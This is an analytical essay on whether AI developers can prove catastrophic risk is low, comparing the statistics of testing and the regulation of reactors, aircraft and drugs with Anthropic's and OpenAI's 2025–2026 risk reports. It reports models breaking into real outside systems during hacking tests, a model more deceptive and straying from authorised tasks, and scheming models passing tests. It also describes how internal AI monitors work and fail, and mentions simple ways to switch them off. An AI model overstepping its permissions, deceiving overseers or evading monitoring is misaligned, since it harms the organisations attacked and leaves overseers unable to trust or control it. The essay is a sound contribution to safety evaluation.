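Even 300 million years is an optimistic figure, because the rule of three relies on assumptions that don't hold for AI. One is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million requests without a failure, but the tests cover only the kinds of request that make up 99% of real use. The failure rate on those kinds is probably below three in a million. The model could still fail on every request in the remaining 1%, so the developer can't show that the overall rate is below 1%, however many more tests of the same kind it runs. Nobody has a list of everything customers will do with a general-purpose model.

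Engineers in other fields often deal with this by testing under worse conditions than they expect. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes in a test will also hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much measurable stress. A model that resists an elaborate attempt to misuse it may still fail against a simple one that nobody tried.

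The rule also treats failures as accidents, but attackers look for them. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a billion ordinary requests, very few users will see them. But an attacker who finds the right wording can get them every time and share it with others. The chance that somebody will find the wording depends on how hard people look, which random testing doesn't measure.

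The next assumption is that each trial provides new information. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, which is why researchers try to measure evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the developer may learn little more from a million passes than from one. An update that fixes one fault can also introduce a worse one, so strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again with each new version.

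Nobody can run repeated trials of a civilisation-ending event, so testers have to look for smaller events that would probably come first, such as a model trying to switch off its monitoring in a simulated company. They can repeat this test thousands of times. But the results don't establish that a catastrophe would be unlikely without such warning signs, so somebody still has to argue for that separately.

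### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

The observer in the software example started from complete ignorance, but a developer doesn't have to. Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief with new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a model is safe after a test are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is from a safe model than from a dangerous one.

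Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher, used this reasoning to explain why he doubted that companies could make high-assurance safety cases for powerful systems. He is concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He suggests limiting the total risk over the company's lifetime to 0.25%, and has some sympathy for a 1% limit. Russell's limit would come to one in 4 million over 25 years, so Greenblatt's 0.25% limit is about 10,000 times looser.

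Greenblatt considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One danger is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. If everything researchers learned about an AI this capable looked favourable, he might put the chance that it was scheming at about 3%, but he gives only about a 15% chance that the evidence would turn out so well.

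Imagine 10,000 models, of which 300 are schemers and 9,700 are safe. A developer gives them all a test that safe models always pass, and wants to reduce the probability that a model is a schemer from 3% to 0.25% if it passes. This means raising the odds that it is safe from about 32 to 1 to 399 to 1. No more than 24 of the 300 schemers can pass, so the test must catch about 92% of them. A safe model is then a little over 12 times as likely to pass as a schemer, a ratio Greenblatt rounds to 13 to 1.

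The developer could also accept the 3% and make a control argument, but the safeguards would then have to stop a schemer at least 11 times out of 12. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction through control without becoming uncompetitive. The 0.25% also has to cover other dangers, including theft of the model and people inside the company using it to seize power. If scheming could account for only half of the 0.25%, the required ratio would double to about 25.

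The likelihood ratio a developer would need depends heavily on both the starting estimate and the limit. The table gives this ratio, assuming that a scheming model would certainly cause a catastrophe.

| Chance of scheming before the new evidence | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.25% | Limit of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None needed | 4 | 1 million |
| 3% | 3 | 12 | 3 million |
| 20% | 25 | 100 | 25 million |

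Two honest reviewers could therefore see the same test result, with a ratio of 12, and disagree about whether the model meets Greenblatt's limit, because one started at 3% and the other at 20%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting estimate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain an important part of safety arguments for similar reasons. A regulator that wanted consistent decisions would have to specify a starting estimate or say whose estimate counts.

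Experiments could in principle support a ratio of 12. Researchers can deliberately train models to scheme and check whether a test catches them. By the rule of three, if the test caught all of about 37 such models, researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 8% of schemers like these. But artificial schemers may be easier to catch than real ones, and Greenblatt doubts that researchers can make realistic enough substitutes. To support a ratio of 3 million, researchers would need to catch about 9 million different schemers in a row.

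Developers could instead try to reach 3 million by combining several kinds of evidence. Six tests with a ratio of 12 each would be enough if they were independent, since 12 to the sixth power is about 3 million. But assuming independence repeats the mistake about the three versions of a program. A schemer clever enough to pass the first test will probably do better than average on the second. If half of the schemers that pass the first test also pass the second, the second test only doubles the odds.

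The chance that the whole approach is wrong sets another limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer has misunderstood scheming in a way that would let schemers pass every test. No amount of testing could then produce a ratio above 100. Starting from 3%, the chance of scheming could fall no lower than about one in 3,200. To reach one in 100 million, the developer would have to be almost certain that its methods worked.

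Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. A clean test run combined with a developer's good record justifies more confidence than either does alone, but they didn't expect the improvement to be dramatic. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) added that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

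### Arguments that don't depend on testing

We can be confident, without 300 million years of testing, that a pocket calculator won't end civilisation, because we know what it is and what it can affect. An argument from how a system works can therefore support a much lower risk estimate than any run of tests, and a developer could make such an argument for a model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous. For a more capable model, the developer would need to understand the model itself, or the barriers around it, well enough to explain why a catastrophe couldn't happen.

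Mathematical proof is the most ambitious way to do this. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for software that solved small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may leave out whatever causes the accident. This is a serious difficulty for AI that deals with people, because nobody can describe their behaviour completely.

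Engineers can also design systems so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants had separate protection. Aviation regulators instead approved software largely on the basis of how engineers had developed it, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient evidence for such a strict limit. Separate protection would help with AI only if a model that defeated one safeguard would still have trouble with the next.

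Testing alone cannot show that an AI system meets Russell's limit, or any limit close to it. The same arithmetic applied to aircraft software, and it doesn't rule out other arguments for a system's safety. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when no such argument is available, people can deploy the system with limited confidence in its safety, decide not to deploy it, or set a looser limit, at least at first. They thought that setting a looser limit should be an open political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should stretch the technical evidence to avoid that decision.

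## What nuclear power, aviation and medicine had to show, and when

Russell says the AI companies' argument would fail if the makers of reactors, aeroplanes or medicines tried it. Regulators in all three industries do require manufacturers to provide evidence of safety. But they have often accepted evidence that doesn't estimate the probability of disaster, and American regulators licensed nuclear plants for nearly two decades before anyone could calculate that probability properly.

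### Reactors without risk estimates

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. Congress left the AEC to define that standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over regulation. According to its history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method for quantifying the safety of nuclear power reactors existed until October 1975, when about 50 commercial plants were already running.

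Engineers had been trying to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster for 25 years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that an AEC safety committee asked in 1950 for evidence that a disaster at the Hanford plutonium reactors was a one-in-a-million event. In 1953, the head of statistics for General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed estimating the chance of each small malfunction that could lead to a disaster and combining the results. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), the company found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic answers. Its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor might fail, and its statisticians didn't understand reactors.

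A government study in 1957 found that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some experts refused to give a number. That same year, Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. According to one estimate for a 1965 update of the study, a major accident could happen once every 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC decided not to publish the update.

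In 1965, the AEC would therefore have considered an application from a reactor builder that admitted it didn't know how to comply with a limit on risk. But it required designers to list the accidents they considered credible, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of outside power, and to show that the plant could cope with each one under pessimistic assumptions. It also required several layers of protection, including a containment building to hold in radioactive material if the other layers failed.

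Some early rules were very cautious. One set the distance in miles between a reactor and the public at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. The committee behind the formula said its own ignorance made such caution necessary. But the formula proved unworkable even at remote Hanford, where some of the required zones extended beyond the site and the government needed the plutonium for weapons.

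Design rules also depend on knowing what can go wrong. In 1966, experts realised that a molten core in the larger reactors then on order might break through the containment building. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria had required the containment to survive even if the emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The AEC relied instead on making the cooling systems so dependable that a meltdown would not be credible, though it still had no sound way to calculate how dependable they were.

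### The first full estimate and the safety goals

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took about 70 person-years under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His team used fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only when both a pump and its backup fail, and each fails one time in 100. The chance of losing both is one in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but much higher if a fire or a maintenance mistake can disable both.

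The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that regulators had long assumed for a major accident. But it estimated that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, and that the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was one in 100 million. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

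Outside reviewers concluded in 1978 that this range was much too narrow, partly because the data were sparse and partly because the team couldn't quantify failures with a shared cause. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, accepted their findings and said in a policy statement that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable (Lewis, 1979).

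Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and several human errors. The study had identified both as major sources of risk, whereas regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Engineers had therefore learned something important about where the danger lay, even though the estimate was unreliable. This weakens the case for dismissing risk estimates altogether, but it doesn't show that they are good enough to use in deciding whether a plant may operate.

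The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, after a two-year evaluation of a draft version. The main numbers from this period were as follows.

| What the number covers | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person living within a mile of a plant | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | Safety goal, 1986 |
| Fatal cancer among people living within ten miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | Safety goal, 1986 |
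| Large release of radioactive material | One in a million per reactor per year | Proposed guideline, 1986 |
| Severe damage to the core | One in 10,000 per reactor per year | Benchmark, 1990 |

The *Reactor Safety Study* put an American's yearly risk of dying in any accident at one in 1,600, so the first goal came to about one in 1.6 million a year. Russell's figure of one in a million for a meltdown matches the guideline for a large release. The benchmark for core damage is 100 times looser, at one in 10,000 a year, and the world's reactors have not met even that. In about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown for every 4,000 reactor-years, although most of these reactors were outside the United States and a single tsunami led to three of the meltdowns.

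The NRC did not make individual plants prove they met these numbers. It decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were still too large to use the goals as licensing standards, and instead used them to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough. It had also left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. In 1993, it gave up trying to define a "large release".

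One of the goals was that nuclear plants should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity. In 1980, the NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large plant produces in a year. They proposed a limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity. Russell's limit for AI does not take account of what people would use instead of AI.

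### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a stricter limit, and manufacturers do have to show that they meet it. Regulators started from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. The next step, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, was to assume that a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that would each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally gives each failure a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

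The number 100 was assumed for convenience rather than counted. But the starting point was a measured accident rate that passengers already tolerated. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, so a regulator would have to choose a total acceptable rate before dividing it up.

Manufacturers can calculate the risk for pumps, wires and other parts whose failure rates they know, but a low probability alone isn't sufficient. The US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and "not result from a single failure". An aircraft therefore can't depend on a single bolt, even if an engineer calculates that it will break only once in a trillion hours. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, likewise advises that a single safety technique, such as a backup system, is seldom enough.

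Testing can't show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators judge how carefully the manufacturer developed it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical level, developers must meet 71 objectives, many of which require someone other than the author to check the work.

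Developers must trace every requirement through to the code and the tests, and account for any code that serves no requirement. They must also test that each condition in the code's logic can change the result on its own. If a warning should sound when an aircraft is low with its wheels up, testers must show that it sounds then, and that it stays silent when the aircraft is high with its wheels up or low with its wheels down. Under the standard, completing this work should not be treated as evidence of a particular failure rate.

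A regulator can therefore approve critical software without a measured probability of failure, which supports the companies' view that such a measurement is too much to ask. But the companies would also find DO-178C hard to meet. Nobody writes the billions of numbers inside an AI model to fulfill particular requirements, so a developer couldn't trace what each one is for.

### Medicines and the balance of benefits

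In 1937, an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the product for safety. It killed more than 100 people. The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object by a deadline, normally 60 days.

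This default mattered when a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more evidence. Meanwhile, doctors in other countries discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed around 10,000 children. In 1962, Congress reversed the default, so that a company had to wait for the FDA's approval. It also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and generally required researchers to get trial participants' consent.

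Companies now collect this evidence in stages. After laboratory and animal tests, they usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people, then to up to several hundred, and then to between several hundred and 3,000. They move to the next stage only if the previous one went well enough. But if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be confident only that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. A drug that ten million people take could still harm thousands of them, so companies and regulators continue to watch for problems after approval. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

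The FDA has no general limit on how dangerous a drug can be. It may approve a cancer treatment that kills some patients if the disease would kill many more, and reject a headache pill with a fraction of that risk. Anyone who wants to weigh AI's dangers against its medical benefits can cite this as a precedent. However, patients get most of a drug's benefit as well as most of its risk, and they can refuse to take it. An attack that AI made possible could kill people who never use AI.

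The 1962 law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since it passed, and argued that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Congress has kept the burden of proof on manufacturers since 1962, but later changes have let the FDA accept earlier or weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases.

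### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The scientists who built the atomic bomb faced the question of whether it could end civilisation, which none of these industries had to answer about its product. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world.

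Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in 1946. They compared the energy fusion would produce at each temperature with the energy the hot air would radiate away. Even when they assumed a very high rate of fusion, the losses were always greater, so the fire would go out. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to anything like that temperature. The three physicists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

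Their report didn't give a probability. The figure people often quote comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that anybody had found a small chance and said the reaction was impossible.

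In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate an equivalent number, the "Compton constant", which is the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He said it wasn't enough for a company to feel good about its system. His own estimate was over 90%. He hoped that if several companies calculated the number and agreed on it, governments would have the political will to adopt a common safety regime.

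A published estimate would at least let outsiders examine a company's assumptions. But the bomb is a poor precedent for asking for a percentage. The physicists were convincing because they knew how hot gas loses energy and found that the reaction would die out even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Nobody has comparable equations for an AI system's behaviour. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may produce a very wide range instead of a clear line, and a Compton constant would probably have the same problem.

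The precedent better supports asking developers for an argument that a catastrophe can't happen even on pessimistic assumptions. A developer might be able to make one for a weak model, as the physicists did for their bomb. Such an argument can still be wrong. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. The fallout poisoned islanders and a Japanese fishing crew.

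### Have AI companies lowered the standard?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop its standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, and they focus mainly on military uses of AI.

In established practice, as they describe it, society first decides how much risk to accept for a particular use. Engineers turn that decision into numerical targets, and a safety case shows whether the system meets them. For example, engineers grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed. The strictest grade allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 uses, and the loosest allows up to one in ten.

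Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have muddled these steps. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses a safety case to help set a target for its safeguards, although someone outside the company should set that target before the safety case is made. They also object to promises that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the companies don't define the term or give a probability. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the system meets standards it was never tested against.

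This criticism is fair wherever companies use the terms without doing the corresponding work. Feakins and colleagues similarly worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has already built. But no government has set a limit for general-purpose AI, so it is misleading to say that the companies have lowered an established one. Khlaaf and West recognise this, and argue that the companies are filling the gap with limits that suit them.

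They also make the nuclear precedent sound more orderly than it was. They write that the United States developed its risk thresholds through broad democratic deliberation, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. The NRC did hold public workshops and invite comments on its safety goals, but that was in the 1980s, when dozens of plants were already running. Early in the arms race, the AEC kept the Hanford reactors operating although its own advisers considered them the least safe it had.

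Khlaaf and West rely heavily on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and others should decide which are acceptable. Yet Starr himself proposed numerical limits for nuclear power while working for the electricity industry's research institute. The *Reactor Safety Study* followed his principle more closely, since it estimated the risk and left "a broader segment of society" to decide whether it was acceptable.

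### How far the comparisons apply to AI

These histories support Russell's view that developers should produce the evidence, and the companies' view that it doesn't have to include a reliable probability. A regulator could accept both points by blocking models whose developers hadn't met demanding rules about design, testing and safeguards, without requiring a probability that nobody can calculate. It is less clear whether anybody knows enough about AI to write those rules.

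Other industries can write safety requirements partly because they know what a product is for. The FAA certifies a particular design of aircraft, and the FDA approves a drug for a particular condition. Khlaaf and West conclude that nobody can assess a general-purpose model in the abstract, and that evaluators should examine each use separately. That would work well for a model that helps doctors read scans, but it would do little about biological weapons, because a terrorist would use the model without seeking approval. The nuclear industry's list of credible accidents is a better precedent for such dangers, since regulators could require a developer to show that its safeguards cope with each listed danger, whatever the customer's purpose.

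Deliberate attacks are hard to include in any risk calculation, as the NRC found with sabotage. It specified the kind of attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, without estimating how likely one was. A regulator could similarly require an AI model's safeguards to withstand a skilled team working for a set number of weeks. But attackers can try to trick a public chatbot thousands of times at almost no cost, whereas a gang that fails to break into a nuclear plant is unlikely to get another chance.

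AI companies also understand their products less well than aircraft makers do. Drug companies have managed with limited understanding because trials expose a few people at a time and doctors can count who gets ill. Developers can also release a model in stages to learn about common failures, but this doesn't protect against a failure that is disastrous the first time it happens. Feakins and colleagues suggest looking at decisions earlier in development, such as changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or considering whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to follow. Such evidence doesn't require a full understanding of the finished model, though somebody would still have to check that the changes worked.

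AI companies' best reason for saying that older methods don't fit is that their products change quickly. Developers often replace their models within months, while drug trials take years and the FAA's 1988 guidance on aircraft systems lasted until 2024. But aircraft and drug makers have to produce new evidence for a significant change however quickly they want to make it, which is one reason they make fewer such changes.

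Boeing underestimated the risk of a change when it developed the 737 MAX. It modified an established design by adding software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing didn't class a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would react quickly, and the FAA certified the aircraft. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing corrected the software. An AI company could similarly withdraw a faulty model from its own website, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

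## What developers have been able to show so far

As late as 2024, the essay *Companies' safety plans neglect risks from scheming AI* argued that a developer could make "a great safety case" for any existing language model by showing that it lacked dangerous capabilities. These were, roughly, capabilities that would let somebody cause a global catastrophe if the model's parameters were published. If the essay was right, the trade associations that called such assurances impossible that year were wrong, at least about finished models.

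The essay's author didn't expect this to last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to test models before release and add safeguards to any that crossed a threshold. Those safeguards were mainly meant to stop customers from misusing a model, and would do little if the model worked against its developer, for instance by writing a hidden flaw into the company's software and using it to take over the computers it ran on. The author doubted that any company could show that the first dangerous models were trustworthy, and recommended control arguments instead. A developer might give a model 100,000 coding tasks like those it would do inside the company, and have people check the results closely enough to catch even rare sabotage.

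### Claude Opus 4 and the biology filters

The inability argument failed first for biological weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out serious help with them for every model before Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In one of its trials, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, although the trial didn't establish that it had. The company released the model with the stricter safeguards it had prepared for models that did cross the threshold.

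From then on, Anthropic had to argue that its safeguards would stop a model that might be able to help from doing so. In October 2024, it had described plans for automatic filters to block dangerous exchanges as they happened, other monitors to review conversations afterwards, and staff to respond quickly when somebody found a way round the filters. The company also decided what counted as good enough. Eight days before the release, it changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders.

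The new argument depended on the filters being on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters did not run on the company's exchanges with contractors for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and raised its February rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap may have added little danger. But the February rating relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, and neither Anthropic nor anyone relying on the rating knew it.

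### The sabotage ratings

In October 2025, Anthropic published a practice report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, or otherwise act on their own, in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company has since rated it repeatedly under the broader name of misalignment risk, the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions.

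| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

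The summary of the model's system card, the document that describes its tests, first gave the June rating as "low". Anthropic (2026) later corrected the word to match the rest of the text. In April, two months before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic had admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors posed little danger with Mythos Preview but showed "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

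### Inside the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains the most detailed argument so far for any of these ratings. It is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three parts: known faults in its models, unknown faults that affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown faults that appear only in particular circumstances. The risk from each is the chance that the fault exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic claims, for example, that a severe, widespread and unknown fault is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a fault exists.

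The formula is sound, but the company fills it in with words instead of numbers. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5 to 20% and "likely" for 55 to 80%. If Anthropic meant something similar, there would be a 1 to 9% chance of a severe, widespread fault that the safeguards failed to contain. If one in ten such faults led to a catastrophe, the risk would be between 0.1% and 0.9%, a range that includes Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%. If one in 10,000 did, the risk would be between one and nine in a million. Any of these figures could be described as "low", but all of them are above Russell's limit.

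In February 2026, Anthropic introduced its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would lean towards "medium" himself. On automated research, Anthropic writes that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood.

The evidence for these claims is more substantial than the ratings. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. In tests, they struggle to reason about a plan without writing it down and to disguise what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail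 if this one were false. A model that was good at hiding its abilities might also hide them in these tests, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its argument.

Anthropic also uses AI monitors to catch misbehaviour inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, one of them reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might do something with serious consequences. A second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining exchanges a week. Anthropic knows of simple ways to switch the monitoring off, but is somewhat reassured that its models didn't mention them when asked to guess the system's weaknesses.

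Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, and the models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic didn't discover the incidents until the summer of 2026. It found three by searching about 141,000 test records after similar events at OpenAI, and the fourth in August, in records that the first search had missed. The fourth incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated that model's sabotage risk in February.

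Three incidents in 141,000 tests is a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer who runs 3,000 tests has about a 94% chance of seeing no misbehavior. A wider search of 481 million records found no further incidents as bad as the four already known, which suggests that such incidents are rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

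Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because of these incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". It treated doubt about its evidence as a reason to report a higher risk, as a cautious regulator would want, but the higher rating didn't require it to withhold anything.

Anthropic's policy requires that the benefits of its models justify the risk. The report discusses benefits in a separate section about what the company contributes by operating at the frontier of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the general case that AI could do a great deal for medicine and the fight against poverty, and that a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt better practices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These are reasons for the company to exist, and they would support releasing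 almost any model it made. Deciding whether to release a particular model would require comparing its benefits with the harm it might do, and describing the risk as "low" is too vague for that comparison.

### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has reviewed most of these reports. Its strongest criticism concerned automated research, which could accelerate AI development beyond what people can manage. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating.

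In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that the company's models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July, which is defined as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. He objects to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

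The estimate is 1.9, but the true figure might be three, so Anthropic can't rule out that the threshold of two has been crossed. In May 2025, it treated a biology threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that it had been, and on the same reasoning it should have treated the threshold of two as crossed. Anthropic had planned to finish several security and monitoring projects by the time its models reached this threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks it is not close to completing them all. Anthropic can answer that the threshold is only an early warning, and that METR agrees the risk of catastrophe was low.

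Outsiders can check METR's conclusions only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR and Anthropic's researchers had that evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it. Three METR staff also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review but could have vetoed it, a power that an aircraft maker does not have over the FAA's conclusions.

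### Models that companies held back

The clearest case of a company cancelling a release over safety is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Because OpenAI had found a problem, even a regulator who bore the burden of proof might have blocked the model.

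In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that it scored about the same as the older model on most alignment tests. That would fit a standard that requires a new model to be no worse than the one already on sale. Such a standard limits marginal risk but does not establish whether the older model was safe enough.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 is closer to what Russell has in mind. Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were not yet good enough, but did not say that it had found a particular model to be dangerous. The company can decide for itself when the filters have improved enough, and the pause does not stop its own staff from using new models.

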